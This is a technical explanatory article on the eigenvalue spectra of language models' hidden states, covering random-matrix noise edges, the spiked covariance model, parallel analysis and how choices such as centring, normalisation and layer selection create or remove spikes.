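# Eigenvalue spectra of language models' hidden states: the bulk, the spikes and what they encode

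## What is the eigenvalue spectrum of a language model's hidden states?

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers. The eigenvalue spectrum of the hidden states lists, from largest to smallest, how much these vectors vary across texts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers often describe such a spectrum as a bulk of many small eigenvalues that lie close together, plus spikes, which are a few much larger ones. The spectrum's shape gives some indication of how many dimensions the model uses, and the directions corresponding to the spikes may reflect something recognisable in the text or in the model's predictions.

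### From text to hidden states

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, works on tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the input it looks up a starting vector of d numbers, the embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and in every layer two components each add something to it. The attention component collects information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward component works on one position at a time. If h(ℓ) is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, the update is, as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

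h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so a layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. This running sum is usually called the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of the architecture on it. A token's hidden state after a given layer is the value of the sum at that point. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so each token has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers after every layer.

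The sum doesn't keep the vector at a fixed length, so transformers also contain normalisation steps. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the d coordinates from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the subtraction and division move every vector onto a sphere of radius √d, inside the hyperplane where the coordinates sum to zero. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Modern models normalise the input to each component but don't normalise the stream itself until after the final layer. "Final hidden state" can therefore mean the vector before or after that last normalisation, and the two can have different spectra.

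The unembedding matrix turns the normalised final state into a prediction. It has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the state is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, illustrates this with the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Raising both logits by the same amount does not affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it.

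### Why the last token of the last layer

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measure the last-token state at the last layer. One reason they give is that attention in these models is causal, which means each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the state at the final token can reflect the whole text. Another is that this vector directly sets the probabilities of the next token, with only the normalisation and the unembedding in between. A third, practical reason is that developers often feed the same vector into further layers built for a particular task.

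Taking one vector per text also simplifies the statistics, because the M vectors come from M separate inputs. Neighbouring tokens in a single text share most of their context, so their vectors are poor substitutes for independent samples.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. They argue that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. This is a good argument against treating the final layer as the model's best general description of a text, but a weaker one against studying it to understand next-token prediction, because that is the objective it specialises in.

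### The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues

To compute the spectrum, a researcher runs M texts through the model and stacks the last-token states into a table F with M rows and d columns. Li and colleagues used 15,000 sequences of web text. After subtracting the mean of each column, the researcher forms the feature covariance

Σ = FᵀF / M,

a square table with d rows and d columns. Each entry on its diagonal is the variance of one coordinate, meaning the average squared distance from that coordinate's mean. The entry in row i and column j is positive if coordinates i and j tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

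We can measure variance along any direction, not just the coordinate axes. If we project every hidden state onto a unit vector v, we get one number per text, and the variance of those M numbers is vᵀΣv. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, so Σv = λv, where the factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a unit eigenvector, vᵀΣv = λvᵀv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the hidden states along that eigenvector. Because Σ is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues add up to the total variance. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, and no other direction has more variance.

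A case with two coordinates can be done by hand. Suppose that four texts produce the hidden states (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mean is zero. The variance of the first coordinate is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second coordinate has the same variance. Their covariance is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The feature covariance is therefore

[[5, 4], [4, 5]].

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), nine times the original vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again. So the eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The axis (1, 0) is not an eigenvector, because the matrix turns it into (5, 4), which points in a different direction. The total variance is 10, which is the sum of both the coordinate variances (5 + 5) and the eigenvalues (9 + 1). The first principal component accounts for 90 per cent of it, so the four texts differ mostly in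 how far the two coordinates rise or fall together, and only a little in how far one rises as the other falls.

A real model has thousands of eigenvalues instead of two, and they are usually shown in a histogram, with the size of the eigenvalue on the horizontal axis and the number of eigenvalues on the vertical. If the spectrum consists of a bulk with spikes, nearly all 4,096 eigenvalues of a model with d = 4,096 form a hump near zero, and a few isolated bars, each one eigenvalue high, appear to the right of it after an empty gap. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, prints such a histogram for the hidden layers of "a deep network", with a red line between the hump and the isolated bars, and interprets the hump as noise-like and the bars as informative structure. The figure illustrates the idea clearly, but its caption names no model or layer, so it is not evidence about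 last-token states in particular. A histogram can also mislead, because eigenvalues that fall steadily as 1,000, 500, 333, 250 and so on would also leave a few isolated bars on the right.

### A direction is not a coordinate

In the worked example, both coordinates have variance 5, so neither stands out when inspected alone, even though one diagonal direction has nine times the variance of the other. Rotating all four states by 45 degrees puts the long diagonal on the first axis, and the covariance becomes [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. The eigenvalues are still 9 and 1, but the large one now belongs to a single coordinate. Because rotation never changes the spectrum, one cannot tell from the spectrum alone whether a spike lies in one coordinate or combines thousands of them.

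The distinction matters because language models do have coordinates with extreme values. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, recorded the last-layer states of eight models on 50,000 fragments of text. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value was among the most extreme 1 per cent of values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

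An outlier dimension need not produce a spike, because it affects the feature covariance only to the extent that its value varies between texts. If we add 100 to the first coordinate of all four states in the example, that coordinate becomes large for every text, but the covariance doesn't change because subtracting the mean removes the 100. Some researchers don't subtract the mean, in which case the largest eigenvalue would rise from 9 to about 10,005.

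Massive activations, a separate phenomenon, are values roughly a thousand times the average. Macocco and colleagues note that they occur only at particular tokens or positions, typically in four coordinates or fewer. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. They persist through the middle layers and fade in the final ones. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer of the eight models they studied.

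Ferrando and colleagues note that a purely linear network has no preferred axes, because one could rotate its internal vectors, undo the rotation at the next step and get the same output. Operations that treat each coordinate separately break this symmetry, so single coordinates can become special. The learned weights of the normalisation are one example, and Macocco and colleagues found signs that large weights there push outlier dimensions up.

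### Other matrices with a bulk and spikes

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on the weight matrices that a network learns in training, rather than on hidden states. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW for the weight matrix W of individual layers and named one of the shapes they found "Bulk+Spikes". In LeNet5, a small, early image classifier, most eigenvalues followed the curve expected for a matrix of random numbers, and a few lay well above the upper end of that curve. In nearly every larger network they examined, the eigenvalues trailed off in a long tail, with no clean boundary between the bulk and the spikes.

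The spectra of language models' weight matrices also vary. The token-embedding matrix of GPT-2 has roughly 10 to 30 outliers above a smooth bulk, according to *How Does Attention Help?* (2026). Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, examined the attention weights of 11 transformers and found far more. In Llama-2-7B, the query matrices, which help to decide where attention goes, have on average 1,519 outliers each among 4,096 values. That is well over a third of the values, too many to fit the picture of a few spikes. The remaining values were not only noise, since deleting a large random share of them lowered the model's score by about 2 percentage points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and by 10 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

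None of this applies directly to hidden states. A weight matrix is fixed once training ends, so we can compute its spectrum without running the model on any text. The spectrum of the hidden states also depends on the texts the model is run on. If a layer turns an input x into Wx, the covariance of the output is W Cov(x) Wᵀ. A direction that W amplifies strongly produces a large eigenvalue only if the inputs vary along it, and a W without spikes can still pass on a spike already in its inputs.

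Some researchers study hidden states or attention outputs through another matrix, which compares the T token positions within one text. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) builds such a T × T matrix for each prompt. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, apply the same noise theory to this matrix and find that its leading eigenvector often lines up with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. These spikes are patterns over positions within a single text, whereas a spike in the feature covariance is a direction along which many texts differ.

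### The questions in dispute

It is not settled whether the spikes are real. With a limited number of texts, chance alone spreads the eigenvalues apart, so a large eigenvalue is evidence of a spike only if it exceeds what noise would produce. Even then, it may be part of a smooth decline from large eigenvalues to small ones. Li and colleagues describe the spectra they measured as power laws, with no gap between large and small eigenvalues.

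A spike, or unusually large eigenvalue, means that the hidden states of different texts differ strongly along some direction, but we can't tell from the eigenvalue alone what that difference encodes. It could be the topic, the language, how common the next token is, or a side effect of the architecture with no linguistic content.

Large variance along a direction does not by itself imply a large effect on the prediction, because the covariance contains no information about what the unembedding does with each direction. This is a reason for caution about the common view, stated in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), that outliers mark structured directions that matter for the task and the bulk is noise-like. Xu's experiments on ten models give another. Changes to the final state along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least moved the logits less than random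 changes of the same length, yet on average they altered the prediction several times as much. Those directions come from the unembedding matrix and not from the feature covariance, so the result does not settle whether a model relies on its spikes or its bulk. It does make it unsafe to dismiss a direction as noise because one measure of it is small.

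## How large must an eigenvalue be before it counts as a spike?

Researchers compute the covariance matrix from a finite sample of texts, so it differs from the population covariance, the matrix that an endless supply of similar texts would give. In the sample matrix, the largest eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. Random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, predicts by how much. The running example below has d = 4,096 dimensions and M = 15,000 texts, so c = d/M ≈ 0.273.

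### Noise alone spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose the hidden states contained only noise, with independent coordinates of mean zero and variance σ² = 1. The population covariance would then be the identity matrix, whose 4,096 eigenvalues all equal 1, but the sample eigenvalues would still range from about 0.23 to 2.32.

The spread comes from accidental correlations. With 15,000 texts, the estimated variance of any single coordinate is accurate to about 1 per cent. The covariance of two coordinates should be zero, and its estimate is typically off by only 1/√M ≈ 0.008, but every row of the matrix contains 4,095 of these errors. The squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, so the average squared eigenvalue is about 1 + 4,095/15,000 ≈ 1.27, while the average eigenvalue stays at 1. The eigenvalues therefore have a variance of about 0.27, which is c, and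 a standard deviation of √c ≈ 0.52.

Marchenko and Pastur worked out the whole histogram in 1967. As Baron derives in *Random matrix theory* (2026), when d and M grow large at a constant ratio c, the density of the eigenvalues approaches

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ), with λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)².

The density is zero outside these two limits, except that some eigenvalues are exactly zero when there are fewer texts than dimensions. The upper limit is called the Marchenko–Pastur edge. In the example, the limits are (1 − 0.523)² ≈ 0.23 and (1 + 0.523)² ≈ 2.32. With 150,000 texts, they would narrow to 0.70 and 1.36. With 2,000 texts, the edge would rise to 5.9 and more than half of the eigenvalues would be zero.

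The noise need not be Gaussian. Dobriban and Owen (2017) note in *Deterministic parallel analysis* that the prediction depends very little on the distribution of the individual values, and that theory developed for Gaussian data has worked well even on genetic data coded as 0, 1 or 2.

In a finite matrix, the largest noise eigenvalue falls slightly above or below the edge. Its position follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, with fluctuations that shrink like M to the power −2/3. A formula from Johnstone, quoted by Dobriban and Owen, gives a scale of about 0.0036 for the example, so the largest noise eigenvalue will nearly always fall within 0.02 of 2.32. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), which applies the theory to weight matrices, therefore counts an eigenvalue as an outlier only when it exceeds the edge by more than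 these fluctuations. At this sample size, a value of 2.4 would be overwhelming evidence against pure noise. Chance is therefore a smaller concern than whether pure noise is the right comparison.

### When a real direction becomes visible

The spiked covariance model, which Johnstone introduced, adds a few real directions to the noise:

Σ = σ²I + θ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + θₖvₖvₖᵀ.

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors, and each θ is the extra variance along one of them. The population eigenvalue along each v is σ² + θ, using that v's θ, and every direction perpendicular to all the v's has variance σ².

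Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, collect the main results on what a sample shows of these directions. If θ exceeds σ²√c, the direction produces a separate sample eigenvalue near

(σ² + θ)(1 + cσ²/θ).

If θ is smaller, the corresponding sample eigenvalue goes to the edge, as it would without any signal. This change is the BBP transition, which Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered for complex-valued data. It affects the direction as well as the eigenvalue. Above the threshold, Baron shows, the squared overlap between the true direction v and the sample eigenvector w (the squared cosine of the angle between them) is

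(vᵀw)² = (1 − cσ⁴/θ²) / (1 + cσ²/θ),

and below it the overlap is zero. For the running example the formulas give:

| Population eigenvalue | Added strength θ | Sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.32 (at the edge) | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.55 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.41 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9 | 10.30 | 0.97 |

The direction whose population eigenvalue is 3 has a sample eigenvalue of 3 × (1 + 0.273/2) ≈ 3.41, give or take about 0.03, which is far beyond the edge. The squared overlap between the estimated and true directions is 0.82, so they are 25 degrees apart. Because the estimated direction points partly into noise, the variance along it on fresh texts would be about 1 + 2 × 0.82 = 2.64, less than both 3.41 and 3. For the top eigenvector of pure noise, the variance on fresh texts would be 1, although its sample eigenvalue was 2.32.

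The direction with a population eigenvalue of 1.4 can't be distinguished from the bulk, because its added strength of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.52. Baron gives the number of texts above which it would separate from the bulk as dσ⁴/θ², which is 4,096/0.16 = 25,600 here. With 100,000 texts, its sample eigenvalue would be 1.54, above the bulk's edge of 1.45, and its squared overlap would be 0.67.

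Principal component analysis misses this direction because it has to search 4,096 dimensions. Someone who already had a candidate direction, such as the average difference between French and English texts in a separate sample, could measure the variance along it directly. If the candidate was right, 15,000 texts would give a variance of 1.4 with a standard error of about 0.02. Even when the spiked model is exactly true, real directions can be too weak for principal component analysis to separate from the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, so Ettori goes too far in writing that eigenvalues within the bulk represent noise.

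### A common mix-up about the threshold

The threshold can be stated as σ²√c for the added strength θ or, equivalently, as σ²(1 + √c) for the whole population eigenvalue σ² + θ. In the example, these values are 0.52 and 1.52.

Some work on activations combines the definition from one form with the number from the other. Ettori defines θ as added variance, as above, but gives the threshold as θ > σ²(1 + √c), and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* gives the same definition and threshold. The error arises because Ettori correctly solves a formula where θ is the whole eigenvalue in units of σ², but then applies the answer to a model where θ is only the added part. Ettori also treats the condition as equivalent to a population eigenvalue above λ₊, which would be 2.32.

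A direction with a population eigenvalue of 2 fails both of these tests, since its added strength of 1 is less than 1.52 and its eigenvalue is less than 2.32. Yet it produces a sample eigenvalue of 2.55, which is above the bulk. The error does little harm to the methods in the two works, because they compare sample eigenvalues with λ₊, which is correct under the model. But it would mislead anyone planning an experiment. An added strength of 1 meets the correct condition with more than 4,096 texts, but it could not meet the mistaken condition on added strength with any number of texts.

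### How hidden states depart from the noise model

*EigenTrack* (2025), a method for detecting false statements in a model's output, treats persistent eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur range as a sign of low-rank structure, meaning structure confined to a few directions. Such eigenvalues are easy to find in real hidden states. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave addition problems to GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have d = 4,096. They recorded the state at the final equals sign in five layers, none of them among the last. For each arithmetical concept, such as the units digit of the answer, they removed the directions that separate its values and set σ² to the average variance of what remained. The largest remaining eigenvalue was on average 6 to 8 times the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge, depending on the model, and at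 most 27 times.

Chance cannot explain a ratio of 6. But the edge is derived for independent samples and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and eigenvalues can exceed it if any of these conditions fails.

Unequal variances alone can push sample eigenvalues past the expected edge. Suppose that half of the coordinates have variance 0.5, the other half have variance 1.5, and no two are correlated. The average variance is still 1, so a researcher who assumed equal variances would put the edge at 2.32, but the sample eigenvalues fill a continuous range up to about 2.90.

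Dependence between texts has a similar effect. If every text in the collection appeared twice, the covariance matrix would be the same as for the 7,500 distinct texts, so the correct c would be 0.546 and the correct edge 3.02. Texts that are related but not identical also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Kumar and colleagues' prompts pair the numbers from 0 to 99 in a fixed template, so many share an operand. EigenTrack's samples are successive steps of a single generated answer, and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* reports results for windows of just 30 tokens.

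The noise variance σ² is also unknown and has to be estimated. Averaging all the eigenvalues mixes the signal into the estimate. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and one dominant direction has a population eigenvalue of 4,097, half of the total variance. The average is then 2, so the calculated edge doubles to 4.64 and the genuine spike at 3.41 falls below it. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* instead bases its estimate on a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, and reports the best compromise between compression and accuracy near the median. That may be a sensible way to tune a compression method, but it does not measure the noise. Even in pure noise of variance 1, the eigenvalues range from 0.23 to 2.32, so the choice of quantile can change the calculated edge by a factor of ten.

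### A smooth decline also crosses the edge

The assumption of equal variance causes the most trouble for the picture of a bulk with spikes. Suppose the population eigenvalues follow a power law with α = 1, so that the j-th is proportional to 1/j, and are scaled to average 1. They begin at 460, 230, 153 and 115 and decline steadily to 0.11. The first 198 exceed the edge of 2.32, although no gap separates them from the rest. Number 198 is 2.326 and number 199 is 2.314, and the edge falls between them only because of the values of c and σ². Setting σ² to the median eigenvalue instead of the mean would lower the edge to 0.52 and raise the number of supposed spikes to 883.

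*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) uses token frequencies to derive a power law for the covariance of token embeddings. It then deliberately divides the spectrum after the first r components and treats the rest as white noise, at a level equal to the average of the remaining eigenvalues. This can be a useful approximation, but it introduces the boundary at r, since the power law has no break there.

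An eigenvalue beyond the edge is therefore good evidence against isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction. It is weak evidence that the hidden states consist of noise plus a few separate signals, because a power-law spectrum, which Li, Agrawal and colleagues report for last-token states, would also have eigenvalues beyond the edge. For the signals to be separate, the population spectrum must have a gap. Even a real gap may not show in a sample, as with the direction whose eigenvalue is 1.4 in the running example.

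### Comparing with shuffled data

A better comparison keeps the coordinates' unequal variances and removes only the correlations between them. The usual method is parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965 with simulated data. Buja and Eyuboglu later replaced the simulations with permutations. The researcher takes the table of hidden states, which has one column per coordinate, and shuffles the values within each column separately. Each column keeps its variance and extreme values, but the numbers in a row now come from different texts. The researcher computes the eigenvalues of several tables shuffled this way, then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest shuffled ones, the second largest with the second largest, and so on until a real eigenvalue is not clearly larger. Dobriban and Owen describe a default of 19 shuffles. If the table contained no correlations, its largest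 eigenvalue would exceed all 19 shuffled ones by chance about one time in 20.

In the four-text example from the previous section, where the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, shuffling each column separately leaves both variances at 5 and makes the covariance zero on average. With many texts following the same pattern, both shuffled eigenvalues would be close to 5, and the original eigenvalue of 9 would be well above them.

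Shuffling whole rows would not change the eigenvalues, because the covariance does not depend on the order of the texts. For this reason, *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) reorders whole word vectors to destroy the sequence of a text while leaving the covariance and all the principal components unchanged.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains why shuffling each coordinate separately works. Shuffling doesn't change the distribution of independent noise. A signal spread over many coordinates keeps its total variance, but shuffling scatters it over many directions, so no single direction stands out. Dobriban proves that, in large tables of independent samples, the method selects the signals that clearly exceed the noise, provided the signals are not too strong and none is concentrated in a few coordinates.

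The last condition matters for language models because a spike may lie mostly in one outlier dimension. Rotating the four-text example by 45 degrees puts its spike in the first coordinate. Shuffling then leaves the eigenvalues at 9 and 1, so the spike no longer looks unusual. Parallel analysis misses it because the method detects only correlation between the coordinates in which the model happens to store its states, not large variance itself.

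Shuffling can also make noise look like signal if the vectors differ in overall length. Suppose the noise has no preferred direction but has variance 0.5 in half of the texts and 1.5 in the other half. The largest eigenvalue before shuffling is then about 2.56. Shuffling mixes values from long and short vectors, which lowers the largest eigenvalue to 2.32, so noise eigenvalues above that would be counted as spikes. The final normalisation removes most such differences in length, so this mainly affects states recorded before it.

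Very strong signals can hide weaker ones, which Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. If the dominant direction in the earlier example, with eigenvalue 4,097, spreads evenly over all the coordinates, it raises the variance of each from 1 to 2, and shuffling turns this extra variance into noise. The threshold rises to 4.64, and the smaller spike at 3.41 fails the test. Dobriban and Owen's remedy is to estimate the dominant direction, subtract it from the data and test again. On a set of human genetic data, however, they thought that this method selected too many components, as ordinary parallel analysis did, and that a version with a stricter threshold was more accurate but conservative. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still lists sensitivity to large signals among the weaknesses of existing versions of parallel analysis.

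None of this solves the problem of the smooth decline. If the directions in the power-law example were spread evenly over the coordinates, shuffling would produce noise with equal variance in every coordinate and an edge at 2.32, and roughly 200 eigenvalues would exceed that edge.

### Testing the directions and the whole spectrum

Another approach tests whether the same directions recur in different samples. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Features Extraction Across Multi-Source Heterogeneous Data*, randomly split a data set into two halves, compute the eigenvectors of each, and compare those of the same rank. They repeat the split and average the absolute cosines. In a simulation with one spike of 5, bulk eigenvalues of either 1 or 0.75, and as many samples as dimensions, the leading eigenvectors of two independent samples had a cosine near 0.79, while the second eigenvectors had a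 cosine near zero. In the running example, the direction with population eigenvalue 3 should have a cosine of about 0.68 between halves of 7,500 texts each, compared with roughly 0.01 for noise.

The method needs no estimate of σ². However, related texts that fall into different halves could make a direction look more stable than it is. A power-law spectrum would also have stable leading directions, but the agreement between the halves should fade gradually with rank, because neighbouring eigenvalues further down lie so close together that sampling mixes their eigenvectors. If there are a few strong spikes above a flat bulk, the agreement should drop suddenly after the last spike.

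The most direct way to compare the two pictures is the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law, which predicts the sample spectrum from any population spectrum. If H(τ) is the density of population eigenvalues and G(z) is the average of 1/(z − λ) over the sample eigenvalues λ, Baron gives the relation as

G(z) = ∫ H(τ) dτ / (z − τ(1 − c + czG(z))).

G appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it numerically for values of z just off the real line. The imaginary part of G then gives the density of the sample eigenvalues. The limit of 2.90 for two groups of coordinates comes from this law. Dobriban and Owen use the law instead of shuffling. They take the measured variances of the coordinates as the population eigenvalues and use the upper edge of the resulting density as the threshold. This gives the same threshold every time, and a cautious user can require an eigenvalue to exceed it by,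 say, 5 per cent.

For hidden states, a researcher could use the law to predict the sample spectrum from a power-law population and from a flat bulk with a few spikes, then see which prediction is closer to the measured spectrum. Inferring the population spectrum from the sample is harder, because sampling blurs the differences between neighbouring eigenvalues and quite different populations can produce similar samples. This form of the law still assumes independent texts, so duplicates and shared templates would distort the comparison as they distort the simple edge.

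## How are the spectra measured, and which choices change the result?

Before testing eigenvalues against noise, a researcher has to choose the texts, the layer, whether to keep one vector per text or one per token, whether to subtract the mean, and how to rescale and summarise the eigenvalues. Several of these choices can create or remove a spike even when the model is unchanged.

### Two protocols

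Li and colleagues collect last-token states on sequences of at most 512 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned English web text. They use the eigenvalues to compute an effective rank and a power-law exponent, both defined below.

Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, also use FineWeb, but they keep the state at every token. They train their own models, which resemble GPT-2 and have 12, 36 or 48 layers. Before fitting an exponent, they divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues (trace normalisation). They then plot log eigenvalue against log rank and fit a straight line within a fixed window of ranks. The window is further down the list for larger models because, they argue, larger models learn more directions, so the poorly learned tail starts at a higher rank number.

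| Choice | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens | 512 sequences of 65,536 tokens for most 12-layer models |
| Vectors kept | Last token only | Every token |
| Rows in the table | 15,000 | 33.6 million |
| Layer | Last | Deepest stored layer |
| Mean | Formula stated for centred states | Subtracted explicitly |
| Summary | Effective rank and exponent | Exponent over ranks 100–200, 200–400 or 400–800, depending on model size |

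Even for the same model, an exponent from one protocol is not comparable with an exponent from the other.

### Texts, layers and tokens

The mix of texts matters because differences between kinds of text add variance. Suppose a collection is half English and half French, and the average states of the two languages are 20 units apart. Each average is 10 units from the overall mean, which adds 10² = 100 to the variance along the line between them. If the states within each language had variance 1 in every direction, the mixed collection would have an eigenvalue of 101, while neither language alone would have a spike. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) analyses each of nine languages separately, so differences between languages don't add variance to its spectra.

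The length limit may also affect the result. It cuts off texts longer than 512 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, whereas shorter texts usually end with a punctuation mark. The last-token states of the two groups could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to what the texts are about.

How much the choice of layer matters depends on the question. Li and colleagues found the same broad pattern over training at different depths. Liu and colleagues used the exponent to predict how much training a run would need, and got the strongest correlations from the deepest stored layer of their 36-layer models. In earlier layers, the correlations were weak or their sign varied between model families.

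Using every token, rather than only the last token of each text, adds the variation within texts to the variation between them. For example, suppose one text has two tokens with states (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and another has two with states (1, −3) and (−1, −3). The eigenvalues are 9 and 1 over all four tokens, 1 and 0 within either text, and 9 and 0 for the two last-token states. In general, if the texts are equally long, the covariance over all tokens is the average covariance within a text plus the covariance of the texts' mean vectors. Using every token also includes each text's first token, whose massive activations can dominate the middle layers.

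Skean and colleagues measure variation within a text and variation between texts separately. Their "prompt entropy" is computed from the token vectors of a single text, and their "dataset entropy" from the mean vector of each text. Li and colleagues compute effective rank from last-token states, so it describes a different set of vectors than dataset entropy does.

### The token-space covariance

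The T × T matrix that compares the tokens of one text looks very different from the d × d feature covariance, but the two are closely related. Let A be the table of one text's hidden states, with a row for each token and the mean row subtracted. If v is an eigenvector of AᵀA with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, then

AAᵀ(Av) = A(AᵀAv) = λ(Av),

so Av is an eigenvector of AAᵀ with the same eigenvalue. The token-space covariance in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* is AAᵀ divided by the number of dimensions. Its non-zero eigenvalues therefore have the same shares of the total as those of the feature covariance of that text's tokens, and its effective rank is the same.

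The spectra differ from those of Li and colleagues because the vectors come from the tokens of one text instead of the ends of many texts. The shape of the matrix affects only the eigenvectors, which are either patterns over positions or directions in the hidden space. A text of 100 tokens has at most 99 non-zero eigenvalues after centring, so its effective rank can't exceed 99, however many dimensions the model uses across texts.

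### Before or after the final normalisation

Li and colleagues' definition of the last-layer state could mean the vector before or after the final normalisation, and the two can have very different spectra. Suppose that four states before normalisation are (10, 1), (10, −1), (20, 2) and (20, −2). Their variances along the two axes are 25 and 2.5, and their covariance is zero, so the first axis carries 91 per cent of the variance. All of the variance along that axis comes from the states' different lengths. RMSNorm divides each state by its root mean square, which turns the four states into two copies of (1.41, 0.14) and two of (1.41, −0.14). All of the variance is then along the second axis.

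The learned weights of the normalisation can create a spike. If 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1 and the model multiplies one of them by 10, that coordinate's variance rises to 100 and produces a spike in the spectrum.

Hidden states can validly be studied before or after the final normalisation. The unembedding matrix acts on the normalised state, so that state is closer to the model's prediction. The state before normalisation contains what the layers have accumulated in the residual stream, including differences in length that normalisation removes.

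### Subtracting the mean

Some procedures leave out the subtraction of the mean and so compute the second-moment matrix instead of the covariance. To see the difference, write each hidden state as x = μ + e, where μ is the mean over all texts and e is the deviation from it. The average of xxᵀ is

S = μμᵀ + μēᵀ + ēμᵀ + Σ,

where Σ is the covariance and ē is the average deviation. Since ē is zero, the two middle terms vanish and S = Σ + μμᵀ.

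The extra term adds |μ|² to the value along the direction of the mean. In thousands of dimensions, this can be large even when the mean of each coordinate is small. Suppose 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1 and mean 0.5. Then |μ|² = 4,096 × 0.25 = 1,024. The covariance has no spike, but the second-moment matrix has one eigenvalue of 1,025 and 4,095 eigenvalues of 1. The spike accounts for 20 per cent of the eigenvalue sum and reduces the effective rank from 4,096 to 1,278.

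Because μμᵀ involves only one direction, leaving the mean in can push at most one additional eigenvalue over any given threshold, so it can't explain ten spikes. Centring removes the offset that all texts share, but it leaves differences between group averages, such as the one between English and French in the earlier example.

In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) call their matrix a covariance, but their algorithm sums the products of the raw vectors without subtracting the mean. Skean and colleagues also use the raw vectors. Li and colleagues give a formula for already centred features but list no centring step in their settings, so reproducing their numbers may require computing the spectrum both with and without centring.

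Centring can also mean subtracting from each vector the average of its own coordinates. Chun and colleagues point out that this generally gives a different dimensionality from subtracting each coordinate's average over the inputs. LayerNorm does only the first kind of centring, so a researcher still has to subtract the averages over the inputs.

### Rescaling coordinates and eigenvalues

Some analysts standardise the data, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that no coordinate dominates just because of its scale. In the four-text example with covariance [[5, 4], [4, 5]], standardising gives [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so the first principal component still has 90 per cent of the variance. If we first rotate the states by 45 degrees, so that the covariance is [[9, 0], [0, 1]], standardising gives two eigenvalues of 1 and the spike disappears. Standardising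 therefore removes a spike that lies in a single outlier dimension but can preserve one that combines many coordinates.

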